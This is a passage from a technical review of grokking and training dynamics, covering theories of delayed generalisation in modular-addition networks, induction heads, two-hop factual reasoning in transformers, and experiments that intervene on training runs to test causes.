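None of these proofs covers grokking directly, because they assume the network trains on the complete addition table, which leaves no unseen sums. He et al. therefore trained a ReLU network on 75% of the table modulo 23, with a weight decay of 2, and observed a memorisation stage followed by two stages of generalisation.

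Memorisation lasted until about step 2,200. In roughly the first 1,000 steps, the network learned pairs whose mirror image was also in the training set, such as 5 + 9 and 9 + 5. Its accuracy on the remaining training pairs fell to zero before it learned those too. By the end of memorisation, test accuracy was about 70%, but only because the network correctly answered the mirror images of training pairs. It failed on sums it had seen in neither order.

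At that point, most neurons already had a leading frequency, mixed with weaker waves at other frequencies. During the first stage of generalisation, the leading waves kept growing while weight decay pruned the rest, and the test loss fell sharply. From about step 10,000, the gradient was so small that weight decay dominated. The weights shrank, and test accuracy rose slowly to 100%.

In the transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied, the weight norm fell sharply as the test loss dropped, but here the norm was still rising while the test loss fell sharply. The memorising and generalising mechanisms appear to have shared neurons, since the same neurons held both the useful wave and the unwanted ones. The growth equations fit what He and colleagues saw, but the explanation of the stages is an interpretation of their measurements and has not been proved.

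### Weight decay as a threshold

Wang and colleagues derived the waves from statistics of the training data, which they call probability signatures, and obtained similar growth equations. They also included weight decay, which determines whether a wave grows at all.

In their network, a neuron has separate input weights for a and b as well as output weights. At each frequency, each of these three parts grows in proportion to the product of the other two, while weight decay shrinks it. If all three have the same size x and their phases are aligned, the equations reduce to

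dx/dt = Cx² − λx,

where C is a constant and λ is the strength of weight decay. The wave grows only if it starts above λ/C. With C = 1 and λ = 0.1, a wave that starts at 0.2 takes off after about 7 time units and one that starts at 0.11 after about 24. A wave that starts at 0.09 dies out. A long wait can therefore mean that a wave began only just above the threshold.

Wang and colleagues tested how weight decay affects networks trained on 80% of the addition table, with a tenth of the training answers replaced by random ones. With no weight decay, the networks learned every training answer, including the random ones, and got none of the test answers right. With a weight decay of 0.0001, they learned the random answers and also generalised. With 0.0005 they generalised and forgot the random answers, and with 0.001 they did not converge. As the networks learned, most neurons shrank towards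 zero, while a few grew and developed a clear frequency. Nearly all of that growth came from the correct examples.

The theory does not fully explain the result without weight decay. If λ is zero, the equation has no threshold and every wave can grow, yet the network failed on the test data. The failure must involve something that the equation leaves out, such as the effect of incomplete data once the weights are large.

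### What drives growth after memorisation

Memorisation creates a further difficulty because it reduces the error that drives the circuit's growth. In the two-factor example, the factor (1 − w) is the remaining error. If memorised answers have already reduced this error to 0.01 and hold it there, the equation becomes approximately dw/dt = 0.02w. Then w takes about 576 time units to reach 10% instead of 5.8, and it would not grow at all if the error were zero.

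Tian (2025), in *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking*, identified what keeps the growth going in two-layer networks trained with squared error. Tian divides training into three stages:

1. **Lazy learning.** The output layer fits the training answers using the random features of the hidden layer, which barely changes.
2. **Independent feature learning.** Each hidden neuron learns a feature without regard to the others.
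3. **Interactive feature learning.** Neurons with similar activations push each other apart, and the gradient concentrates on features that the network still lacks.

The lazy stage resembles the one Kumar and colleagues described, but Tian also calculated the gradient that reaches the hidden layer during this stage. After the output layer has settled, this gradient is roughly proportional to the strength of weight decay. Weight decay prevents a perfect fit, and the small remaining error carries information about the right answers. In an experiment on addition modulo 71 with 2,048 neurons and 2,016 training examples, networks grokked with weight decay of 0.0002 but not without it.

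Tian argues that memorisation has to come before feature learning because it makes the gradient informative, but another of Tian's results weakens this claim. When the output weights start at zero, the gradient carries the useful signal almost immediately, and networks initialised this way learned features sooner. Evidently, the output layer has to start learning before the network can learn features, but it doesn't have to finish memorising.

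In the second stage, each neuron climbs an energy function,

E(w) = ½‖Ỹᵀσ(Xw)‖²,

where w now stands for the neuron's input weights, X for the training inputs, σ for the activation and Ỹ for the right answers with their average subtracted. The energy is high if the neuron responds differently to inputs with different answers. For the complete addition table with an odd modulus and the activation x², Tian proved that every peak of this function is a wave with a single frequency.

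Removing training examples distorts the peaks. Tian proved that the peaks survive with high probability if the number of examples is at least a constant times M log M, where M is the modulus. The table has M² entries, so the share of entries needed for training falls as log M/M. It should be about 3.6 times smaller for modulus 127 than for modulus 23. The boundary in Tian's experiments followed this formula closely.

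Near the boundary, the general solution may not be the highest energy peak. When the network trained on 20% of the table modulo 127, learning rates of 0.001 and 0.002 led to waves, while a rate of 0.005 led to a solution with much higher energy that did not generalise. The smaller learning rates apparently kept the network on the lower peak it reached first.

The three stages also help explain why some networks never grok. A network may be stuck in lazy learning, or it may have finished learning features that don't generalise. Training loss is low and test loss is high in both cases, but in the first the hidden weights have hardly moved.

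The evidence for the third stage is less developed. *Feature Repulsion and Spectral Lock-in* repeated Tian's set-up, checked the 200 most similar pairs of neurons, and confirmed the rule that determines whether two neurons repel each other. That rule follows from matrix algebra, so the check does not show when repulsion starts to affect training. Tian's theorem doesn't specify this either.

### A rival account based on the optimiser

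Most of these theories use gradient flow or something close to it, which leaves out the details of the optimiser. Acharya and Dhakal (2026), in *Grokking as a Variance-Limited Phase Transition*, argue that those details set the delay. They used AdamW, a common optimiser that divides each weight's step by √v + ε, where v is a running average of the squared gradient and ε is a small constant. Training can settle in a region only if its sharpness, the steepest curvature of the loss there, is below

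(2/η)(√v + ε),

where η is the learning rate. On their account, the general solution is too sharp for the network to enter until v has grown.

For addition modulo 41, the general solution was 721 times sharper than the initial limit, and the network took about 200,000 steps to reach that solution. However, the initial limit was calculated from ε alone, so the ratio depends partly on the choice of ε. A rise in v could also accompany the transition without causing it.

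The explanation cannot apply to all grokking, because Kumar and colleagues produced grokking with plain gradient descent. In Acharya and Dhakal's networks, the delay also disappeared for moduli of 67 and above, whereas Nanda and colleagues' transformer had a long delay at a modulus of 113. Acharya and Dhakal's results are better evidence that the optimiser can change the delay than that it explains why delays occur.

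### Mean-field attempts

Mean-field theory, a method from statistical physics, takes each neuron in a large population and replaces the influence of the others with an average. The solution has to be self-consistent, because the neurons together produce the average to which each one responds. Rubin and colleagues used this approach to argue that grokking is a first-order phase transition. *A solvable model of feature learning in a nonlinear network* (Mainali, 2026) describes their model as an equilibrium model, which means that it covers the end of training but not the delay before the network generalises.

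Lin (2025), in *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, analysed a network trained on modular addition using the empirical neural tangent kernel. This kernel records, for each pair of examples, how much a small training step on one would change the network's output for the other. Its strongest patterns matched families of Fourier features, and changes in these patterns during training could be used to detect grokking.

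*Progress Report* (Lin, November 2026) describes an attempt to explain two of these observations with mean-field theory. After the network learned its features, a gap separated the strongest patterns from the rest, and during learning the patterns rotated towards the features. Lin worked through an earlier equilibrium analysis and carried out a new dynamical one. Only a dynamical analysis could address the delay, because it follows the population through training. By the time of the report, Lin had decided to deprioritise the kernel as a tool for finding features.

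He and colleagues point out that earlier mean-field work on modular addition, which averages over neurons, left open how frequencies compete within a single neuron.

### Whether the theories needed the circuit

Jermyn and Shlegeris derived the two-factor argument for arbitrary target matrices, without reverse-engineering a network, and it applies wherever parts multiply. But it doesn't identify u and v in a particular network. To plot the logarithm of a circuit's strength before the network generalises, researchers need to know what to measure, and for modular addition they learned that from the fully trained network.

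He and colleagues relied more directly on knowledge of the circuit. Their equations describe how the single frequencies and the doubled phase form, and earlier studies had already found both patterns in trained networks. Without those studies, the researchers would have had little reason to track 2φ − ψ.

Wang and colleagues' derivation does not use the circuit, so in principle someone could have written it before 2022. But they knew which answer to expect, which makes it hard to judge whether they would have found it unaided. Their prediction of a frequency for XOR is a fairer test because it extends the method to another operation. Tian's energy function also follows from the gradient alone, but finding its peaks required representation theory, which Chughtai and colleagues had already used to describe trained networks. A stronger test would be to predict the features for a task whose circuit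 nobody has found, then look for them in a trained network.

Theory has also produced results that reverse-engineering did not. Tian's analysis gives a formula for how the minimum number of examples needed to train a modular addition network grows with the modulus. Examining a trained network does not reveal that number.

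## Applying the method to language models and factual reasoning

A modular-addition network learns one task, and researchers have a formula for what the trained network computes. A language model learns to predict the next token of any text, so it acquires many abilities in one training run, and nobody has a formula for most of them. Researchers have had the most success with abilities narrow enough to test on artificial text, such as repeating a phrase or combining two facts.

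### How two attention heads continue a pattern

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines in-context learning as a model's tendency to predict tokens late in a text better than tokens near its start, and measures it by the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. The paper explains this tendency mainly through induction heads, each of which depends on a previous-token head in an earlier layer. Suppose the text so far is "Mrs Dursley met Mrs", with one token per word. The previous-token head stores at "Dursley" the information that the token before it was "Mrs". At the second "Mrs", the induction head uses that information to attend to "Dursley" and raise its probability as the next token.

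1. At "Dursley", the previous-token head attends to the token just before and adds a record of it to the residual stream. The stream at "Dursley" now contains the information that "Mrs" came before.
2. At the last "Mrs", the induction head computes its query from the current token. The query matches the key at "Dursley", because that key includes the record of "Mrs".
3. The induction head attends to "Dursley" and copies it, which raises the logit for "Dursley" as the next token.

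The same steps work on random tokens, so the model does not need to have learned which names usually follow "Mrs". The steps normally require two layers because an attention score depends only on what the stream contains at two positions, and without an earlier head, the stream at "Dursley" contains nothing about the preceding token. The induction head has nothing to match until the previous-token head works, so the circuit resembles the multiplied factors that Jermyn and Shlegeris linked to sudden drops in loss.

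### The bump in the loss curve

In models with at least two layers, the in-context learning score rose from under 0.15 to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, then stayed there. A score of 0.4 means the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. The loss curve also steepened briefly, leaving a visible bump. One-layer models had no bump and developed little in-context learning. This sudden change is not grokking, because the models never saw the same text twice and so had no fixed training set to memorise first.

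To find induction heads, Olsson and colleagues showed each model a random sequence of tokens twice and measured how strongly each head attended to the token that had followed the current one the first time. Heads with high scores appeared in the same window as the bump. Unlike restricted loss, this score doesn't depend on the finished network, so researchers can calculate it at any checkpoint. However, it identifies a behaviour, not the algorithm that produces it. Olsson and colleagues saw signs that GPT-2 produces the same behaviour differently, by retrieving the position of the earlier occurrence and moving one place along.

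Predictions for single tokens changed as expected from the circuit. In the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models became much better at predicting the last token of "The Dursleys", which occurs several times. They became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs". The loss curve averages these opposite changes.

The researchers then changed the architecture so that a single head could do the work of two. They mixed each position's key with the key before it,

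k′ⱼ = s·kⱼ + (1 − s)·kⱼ₋₁,

where training sets s between 0 and 1 for each head. With these "smeared" keys, one-layer models developed in-context learning, and two-layer models developed it earlier than usual. This is better evidence than timing alone, although smeared keys could also help other mechanisms that use the preceding token. Researchers have since clamped parts of the induction circuit during training, which tests more directly what sets its timing.

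In small models without MLPs, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. The table gives the researchers' own ratings of the evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning.

| Evidence | Small models without MLPs | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both appear at the same time | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Smeared keys shift both | Medium | Medium | Weak |
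| Ablation of heads | Strong | Medium | Not done |

The larger models, with up to 13 billion parameters, are harder to study. A full set of ablations takes about 21 times as much compute for a model ten times the size, because there are more heads to remove and each test takes more computation. The researchers also had only 14 or 15 checkpoints per large model, each at twice the step number of the last, so at most one fell between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, compared with about 50 for small models. With so few checkpoints, two changes can seem to coincide even if one came well before the other.

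Olsson and colleagues thought the most compelling alternative was that many circuits combining heads from different layers form during the bump. In a large model, those circuits could together contribute more than induction heads do. The mechanism could also change after the bump even though the score stays constant, because the loss at token 50 keeps falling and a fixed improvement on it may become harder to achieve. In their largest model, some heads that passed the repetition test also matched words across languages, so induction heads can do more than literal copying. However, these were selected examples and don't show how much of the model's in-context learning such heads explain.

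### Combining two facts

*Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* applies circuit analysis to a task closer to ordinary grokking. A model that has learned that Barack's wife is Michelle and that Michelle was born in 1964 should be able to complete "Barack's wife was born in". To do so in two hops, it has to find Michelle, the bridge entity, and then look up her year of birth.

The researchers invented 2,000 entities and 40,000 random facts about them. They trained an eight-layer transformer on all the facts and on many two-hop questions drawn from 95% of them. In one run, with 7.2 two-hop questions per fact, training accuracy passed 99% at about step 14,000. By then, accuracy on new two-hop questions about the same facts had reached at most 9.2%. It approached 100% only after roughly 700,000 steps, about 50 times as many. Generalisation was both delayed and slow, as in Power and colleagues'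 million-step run.

To find out what changed, the researchers combined two techniques. The logit lens multiplies an internal state by the output weights to see which token it most resembles. Causal tracing tests whether the model uses the state. For the question about Barack, it works as follows:

1. Run the model on the original question and record its answer.
2. Run it again with "wife" replaced by another relation that leads to a different answer, and save the state at that position in the middle of the network.
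3. Repeat the original run with the saved state in place of the original one, and check whether the answer changes.

The causal strength is the share of examples in which the answer changes. The researchers calculated it at successive checkpoints on 300 training questions, which the model always answered correctly. When grokking began, the logit lens already showed the bridge entity in layer 5, but replacing that state had very little effect on the answer. The effect became much larger as the model generalised. Meanwhile, the second relation ("born in" in the example) became easier to read from layer 5 at its own position. The researchers concluded that the model at first mostly recalled whole answers, and that layers 5 to 8 gradually learned to perform the second hop.

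"Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners" explains the shift from memorisation to generalisation by circuit efficiency. If there are N single facts and φ two-hop questions per fact, a memorising circuit must store (1 + φ)N items, which is 8.2N at φ = 7.2 and 19N at φ = 18. The two-hop circuit needs at most 2N, one copy of each fact for each hop. At φ = 18, the model reached 96.7% accuracy on new questions before it had finished fitting its training data.

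### Facts the model never combined

After 2 million steps, the model still had zero accuracy on two-hop questions about the remaining 5% of facts, which it had seen only individually. Two test curves, one rising and one flat, would show this failure but not its cause.

The circuit's layout may explain this. The lower layers look up the first fact and the upper layers look up the second, each from its own stored copy. Training does not push the upper layers to store a fact that is never used as the second hop. On these questions, the right bridge entity and second relation could still be read from layer 5 with the logit lens, which suggests that the failure occurred higher up. As expected from this explanation, accuracy improved when the researchers made layers share weights, which let later layers use facts stored in earlier ones.

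They also trained a model to compare two entities, for example by age. This model looked up both values at the same time in the lower layers, so it needed only one copy of each fact. It also grokked, but it could then compare entities using facts that had not appeared in any training comparison.

### Whether grokking creates a new path

In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, Kaiyu He, Mian Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that grokking does not create a new way of reasoning. They used a transformer whose layers share weights and trained it on similar data. The model fitted its training data by about step 100,000. Over the next 200,000 steps, it began to produce the correct bridge entity for questions about facts it had never combined, but its answers stabilised only after a million steps.

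They then trained another model with extra questions that used each of these facts in both positions. Within 300,000 steps, the right bridge entity appeared in the intermediate layers for every test question the model answered correctly. The two models also learned new facts about equally well. Kaiyu He and colleagues concluded that both models follow the same path, which forms early for familiar facts, and that grokking gradually connects the remaining facts to it.

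Their design can show that a long wait is unnecessary when the training data includes enough combinations. It provides weaker evidence that the two models compute their answers in the same way, because the only check was the logit lens. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, the bridge entity was readable even while the model hardly used it, and only causal tracing detected the change. However, causal tracing of a model that groks cannot show whether it could have reached the same circuit faster with other data. The studies also used different architectures, so their results do not directly conflict.

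Kaiyu He and colleagues also found what they call fake grokking, in which accuracy still rose late but the right bridge entity did not appear in the intermediate layers. This happened when the extra questions used the neglected facts only in the second position. The logit lens can miss information stored in an unfamiliar form, so this result alone does not prove that the model used another method. However, after further training, the model also failed to combine new facts with old ones, unlike the models in which the bridge entity had appeared.

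Even those models learned only part of the general rule. After learning 2,000 new facts, the models could often use a new fact for the first hop and an old one for the second. When the second hop required a new fact, they found the bridge entity but usually failed to answer.

### Looking for grokking in pretraining

A language model is usually trained on each passage about once during pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns from a huge body of text. Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for delayed generalisation under these conditions in OLMoE, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They counted a training passage as memorised once its loss became low and stayed close to its final value. To measure generalisation, they briefly fine-tuned ten checkpoints to follow instructions and tested them on mathematics, code, common sense and scientific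 knowledge.

They report local grokking, in which different groups of passages reach a low loss at different times and accuracy on related test questions rises later. They found no single moment when the whole model grokked. The delay before accuracy rose was longer for the groups that the model memorised later.

This evidence is less convincing because of how they formed the groups. They grouped test questions by the training step from which the model always answered them correctly, so each group's accuracy had to rise at a particular step. They then matched these groups to training passages with similar text. The measured delay depends on this matching, but a passage can resemble a question without having helped the model answer it. "Memorised" also has a looser meaning here than in modular arithmetic, because a passage can have a low loss before the model has trained on it.

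Li and colleagues also tracked the model's internal routing. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer contains many MLPs, called experts, and uses only a few for each token. The researchers listed the main experts used for each passage and counted how many changes would turn one passage's list into another's. This number rose as the model memorised passages and fell afterwards, so related passages came to use more similar experts.

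The correlation between this distance and test accuracy ranged from −0.93 to −0.98 across the four subjects, while for validation loss it ranged from −0.58 to 0.55. These figures come from at most ten checkpoints, and two quantities that both change steadily will correlate strongly even if they are unrelated. A short distance is also ambiguous because nearly all passages used the same experts at the start of training. Most importantly, the lists show which experts the model uses but not what they compute.

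### Tracking features across checkpoints

Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, tracked smaller units called features. They used crosscoders, which describe the activations at checkpoint t as a sum,

aₜ(x) ≈ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ,ₜ + bₜ,

where fᵢ(x) is how active feature i is on token x, dᵢ,ₜ is the feature's direction at that checkpoint, and bₜ is a constant. Training the crosscoder keeps most features inactive on any given token. It also makes dᵢ,ₜ very short at checkpoints where the feature is absent, so its length measures how fully the feature has formed.

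The researchers applied the method to 32 checkpoints of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters. In roughly the first 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, the models mainly learned how often tokens occur and which tokens follow which. Most later features began to form around step 1,000. Features that respond to the previous token appeared mostly between steps 1,000 and 5,000, and induction features mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

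This order fits the two-head circuit, but the induction features appeared surprisingly late. Pythia models train on about 2 million tokens per step, so the bump that Olsson and colleagues observed would have ended by about step 2,500. Perhaps a general induction head forms early and specialised features that depend on it form later. Researchers can date the start of induction differently depending on whether they measure heads or features.

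Some features formed gradually and others abruptly, but the checkpoints after step 47,000 were nearly 14,000 steps apart, so a change that looks abrupt there could have taken thousands of steps. The crosscoder also represents each feature as responding to the same tokens throughout training. If a feature's meaning gradually shifted, the crosscoder might show one feature fading while another formed. Such shifts seem to happen, since *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) reports that features changed from detecting particular tokens to detecting more abstract grammatical patterns even after accuracy had levelled off.

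To connect features to an ability, Ge and colleagues tested sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", where the verb must agree with "teachers". Features for plural nouns appeared before features that mark phrases such as "near the desk". Removing a few dozen features disrupted the model's performance, and keeping only a few dozen largely preserved it. The most influential feature changed during training, so no single component's growth accounted for the improvement.

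### The plateau before a model learns facts

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained a model with 44 million parameters on invented biographies that each gave a person's birthplace, employer and four other details. They tested it on new wordings about the same people. The model quickly learned how common each answer was, such as how many people came from each city. Its performance then stayed level for a long time before it began to learn facts about individuals. The length of this plateau was nearly proportional to the number of people.

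The researchers suspected that during the plateau, the model was forming the attention patterns it needed to connect a person's name with the requested detail. Until these patterns exist, the gradient from a wrong answer spreads over irrelevant words instead of concentrating on the name. To test this, they saved one model's attention patterns at different points in training, then trained new models with those patterns in place of their own. Models given patterns saved after the plateau had no plateau. Patterns saved very early were worse than untrained ones, probably because they focused on words such as "works for" instead of the name.

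This intervention on the training run is stronger evidence than a correlation between attention and accuracy. But it replaced every attention pattern at once, so it does not identify which heads mattered. The plateau also occurred in recurrent networks, which don't use attention, so attention heads cannot be the whole explanation. The plateau comes before the model has fitted its training data, as in Barak and colleagues' parity task, so it is not grokking.

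*How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?* (2025) reports that how a model learns new facts depends on their relation to what it already knows. This is a more general reason to examine training.

### When many circuits form at once

When the algorithm is unknown, researchers cannot calculate anything like restricted loss, so they measure how organised the network is instead. *Understanding Knowledge Acquisition and Release in Language Models via Circuits* proposes circuit stability, which is high when a model uses similar circuits for different parts of the same task. The paper hypothesises that grokking occurs when stability rises and forgetting occurs when it falls, and reports supporting evidence from Llama-3.2-1B on tasks including factual recall and logical reasoning. Such a measure can be applied to many tasks, but a model could consistently use a faulty method, so stability alone does not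 establish that the method is general.

Measures that don't require identifying a circuit have the same limitation at this scale. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Lajoie, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) found distinct phases in the activations of OLMo and Pythia models while the loss fell almost steadily. These phases show that the models reorganised, but not which abilities changed.

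Circuits that form together are also hard to separate by ablation. When Olsson and colleagues removed most heads other than induction heads, the in-context learning score appeared to rise. The models had probably lost other ways of predicting some tokens, so the induction heads had more to contribute. The higher score therefore did not show that the models had improved. Such side effects are easier to recognise in a network with one main circuit.

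*Time Course MechInterp* (2025) tracked how components that help a language model recall facts changed during training. Some took on new roles after the model could already answer reliably. Attention heads changed most, while MLPs were more stable. Researchers who trace only the final model's attention heads back through training can therefore miss heads that contributed to recall earlier.

The ability that a circuit should explain can be hard to define. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) taught two copies of a model the same new facts, all worded as "The capital of X is Y". One copy had previously seen other facts in five formats, and the other had seen them only as statements. Both could complete "The capital of X is" almost perfectly. When given "- Capital of X:" instead, the copy trained on five formats was right 97.7% of the time, while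 the other was almost never right, even after four times as much training on the new facts.

The second copy had still stored the facts. When Jang and colleagues replaced its internal state just before the answer with the state from the familiar wording, accuracy on the list format rose from 0% to 96.3%. The model lacked only a way to retrieve the facts in that format, so a flat accuracy curve there would have wrongly suggested that it had learned nothing.

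## Testing causes by changing the training run

A measure can rise before every jump without causing any of them. For example, previous-token heads usually form before the induction heads that build on them. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) trained small transformers on an artificial language in which attending to the previous token was useful in itself. Previous-token heads still formed in all ten runs where Howe blocked induction, so their formation does not guarantee that induction heads will follow.

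Measures such as restricted loss have a similar weakness. Each value is the result of a test of what the network relies on at one checkpoint, but a series of values shows only that two things changed together, as Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) point out in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* To find out what drives learning, researchers have to change something during training and see whether the jump happens earlier or later.

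### Leftovers and backups in a finished network

Ablating the finished network does not settle the question either. In the 2023 essay *Interpretability Creationism*, published in The Gradient, Naomi Saphra compares explanations based only on a finished network to explanations of animal traits that ignore evolution. A structure may have been useful early in training and then lost its function, like the human tailbone, or it may be a side effect that never had a function.

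Ablation can make such a leftover look essential, because removing it gives the rest of the network inputs unlike any it received in training. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv et al., 2023) describes how this could happen. One part of a network may still produce an obsolete signal that another part cancels. Removing the first part leaves the cancelling signal unopposed, so performance drops even though neither part did anything useful.

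Ablating a finished network can also miss parts that mattered during training. Singh and colleagues studied a small transformer with eight heads in its second layer, several of which became strong induction heads. Removing the strongest head from the finished network reduced accuracy by about one percentage point, and removing any other single head had almost no effect. The researchers then retrained the network eight times from the same starting weights, each time with only one of the eight heads active. All eight versions learned the task, but later than the full network, which showed that the extra heads had sped up learning.

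Saphra recommends examining several checkpoints, but adds that causal claims need interventions. Similarly, biologists who study antibiotic resistance expose bacteria to antibiotics instead of waiting for resistance to develop naturally.

### Ways to intervene on training

| Change to the training run | Example | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Clamp a component by fixing its activations at every step | Perfect previous-token attention | What do the other parts still have to learn? |
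| Reward or suppress a structure with an extra term in the loss | Attention between grammatically related words | Does the ability depend on the structure? |
| Supply a structure from the start | Similar representations for sums with equal answers | Was the network waiting for the structure? |
| Hold a scalar fixed | The weight norm | Does its value set the timing? |

Capping a network's rank and removing training data to cause ungrokking are also interventions on training. All such interventions need controls, because a strong enough disturbance will usually prevent grokking whatever it targets. In *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026), researchers confined every update to 16 directions along which the weights had moved in an earlier run, and none of 12 networks grokked. But confining updates to 16 control directions also prevented grokking, so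 the result was little evidence about whether the chosen directions mattered. Weaker versions of the intervention, which only delayed grokking, were more informative.

### Clamping the parts of an induction circuit

Singh and colleagues investigated why induction heads appear suddenly. Each training example contained two handwritten characters with arbitrary labels, followed by a third character that matched one of them, and the network had to give the matching label. Labels changed between examples, so the network had to read them from the current example. Accuracy stayed near 50% while the network guessed between the two labels shown, then jumped to 99.99% as induction heads formed.

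The researchers extended Jermyn and Shlegeris's argument about multiplied factors from two parts to three. If one part is clamped at its final value, two are left to learn, and the loss still drops suddenly after a plateau. If two are clamped, the loss falls smoothly from the start. Researchers can therefore clamp more and more of a circuit until the plateau disappears, when only one part is left to learn.

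| Clamped | Left to learn | Loss curve |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | Plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 iterations |
| Previous-token attention | Everything else | Much the same |
| The whole previous-token step | Matching and copying | Sudden drop over about 75,000 iterations |
| The previous-token step and matching | Copying | Smooth |
| Copying | The previous-token step and matching | Short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 iterations |
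| The previous-token step and copying | Matching | Nearly smooth |

Singh and colleagues concluded that three parts interact to produce the jump: the previous-token step, matching the current character to the earlier one, and copying the label to the output. The jump remained when they supplied previous-token attention, so waiting for that attention can't be the whole explanation. Their results also contradict the common assumption that copying is easy. When they increased the number of possible labels, copying took longer to learn but matching did not. Adding more kinds of character slowed matching instead. Both changes delayed the jump in the full network, but the clamps show that they did so for different reasons.

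Copying developed smoothly when the network trained with perfect attention from the start. A progress measure would not have shown this, because inserting perfect attention into checkpoints from an ordinary run made copying seem to appear suddenly.

But the clamps had side effects. Clamping the previous-token step also separated information that the residual stream normally mixes, which made the task somewhat easier. Forcing every first-layer head to attend to the previous token severely slowed learning, probably because some of those heads normally help with copying. The networks also had only two layers and no MLPs, so other interactions could matter in a language model.

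Experiments on other tasks also suggest that attention is important. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026), a model that had made almost no progress in 10,000 steps learned the task in under 1,000 when researchers biased its attention towards the correct pattern, and its improvement was no longer abrupt. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025) also reports that models learn faster when their attention starts out correct.

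### Suppressing and promoting syntactic attention

Chen and colleagues studied BERT, a language model that learns to fill in words hidden from a text. Some of its attention heads specialise in grammatical relations, such as that between a verb and its object. In ordinary training, this syntactic attention appeared abruptly as the loss began a steep fall, between about steps 20,000 and 30,000. Soon afterwards, scores rose on BLiMP, which tests whether the model prefers the grammatical sentence in each pair.

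The order suggests that syntactic attention helps the model learn grammar. But among 25 BERT models trained with different seeds, those with more syntactic attention were no better at grammar. To test the link directly, Chen and colleagues changed the loss to

L = L₀ + λ Σ γ(x, y),

where L₀ is the usual loss and γ(x, y) is the strongest attention between two grammatically related words. A positive λ suppresses syntactic attention and a negative one promotes it. The table gives averages over three seeds after 100,000 steps. GLUE is a set of language-understanding tasks on which the researchers fine-tuned each model.

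| Syntactic attention | Loss | GLUE | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Suppressing syntactic attention lowered the BLiMP score, which is evidence against the view that such attention is only a by-product. Promoting it did not improve grammar and made the model much worse overall, so more of it is not always better. Chen and colleagues conclude that syntactic attention is necessary for handling complex grammar. The average score doesn't support so strong a claim, because the suppressed models still reached 0.67, while guessing would give 0.50.

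When syntactic attention was suppressed, the loss had a separate early drop at about step 6,000. Chen and colleagues think the model was learning an alternative strategy that normally competes with syntactic attention. Lifting the suppression before this drop let syntactic attention develop, sometimes more strongly than usual. Lifting it during the drop produced the worst models, and lifting it long afterwards did not restore the usual spike in syntactic attention. Suppressing syntactic attention for 3,000 steps gave a small benefit, but this was no longer significant with longer training.

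The penalty may have blocked more than attention to grammar, because grammatically related words are often close together and informative about each other in other ways. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that something closely associated with syntactic attention could be responsible instead. Penalising attention between equally close but grammatically unrelated words would help to separate the two explanations.

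### Supplying structure for modular addition

Howe (2026), in *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay*, tested whether generalisation lags behind memorisation because the right internal structure has yet to form. Howe trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 97, using 30% of the addition table. Howe sorted the training examples into groups, varying what the members of a group had in common, and added a loss that pulled representations within each group together and pushed different groups apart.

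In the companion paper *What Makes a Representational Prior Work?* (2026), Howe added groups in which a and b each fell in the same block of ten numbers.

| Training | Generalised within 50,000 epochs |
|---|---|
| No extra loss | 10 of 10 |
| Groups with the same a + b | 22 of 30 |
| Groups with the same a − b | 14 of 15 |
| Random groups of the same sizes | 0 of 20 |
| Groups from the same blocks of ten | 1 of 15 |
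| No extra loss, but the weight norm copied from a + b runs | 0 of 15 |

The random groups show that an extra loss of this form is not enough to produce generalisation. They are a harsh control, because the network can satisfy them only by memorising. The blocks of ten follow a simple rule, but they still prevented nearly all the networks from generalising in time. Grouping by a − b is also wrong for addition, but it requires the same waves in the embedding as a + b. Howe concludes that a supplied structure must be compatible with the features of the general solution, even if it doesn't match the answers.

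The evidence that the right structure speeds up grokking is weaker. At the strongest setting, grouping by a + b made six of ten networks generalise earlier, in the best case at epoch 2,000 instead of 5,500. Across all settings, though, 8 of the 30 networks trained with the extra loss failed to generalise in time, while every network trained without it succeeded. Howe attributes the failures to the weight norm, which the extra loss raised from about 50 to between 105 and 150. Holding the norm at 45 removed the failures and made grokking a median of 8.6 times faster than in ordinary training.

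The norm was enough to explain that speed-up, which first looked like a benefit of the supplied structure. Howe's companion paper included the missing control, which held the norm near its best value without any grouping, and the networks trained this way generalised just as fast. The grouping did make the timing depend much less on the norm. Each increase of 10 in the held norm slowed ordinary training about 31-fold, but slowed training with the grouping by only 22%. These figures come from three seeds per value.

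Brief exposure to the grouping provides better evidence for the role of structure. When Howe applied the a + b grouping for only the first 2,000 epochs, all ten networks generalised, at a median of 2.7 times the usual speed. Grouping only mirror-image pairs, such as 5 + 9 and 9 + 5, gave the same median speed-up and worked in all 15 runs, even though this grouping gives the network no information about the answers. Both results support the view that structure formation limits the speed of grokking, but they don't establish that it accounts for the whole delay in an ordinary run.

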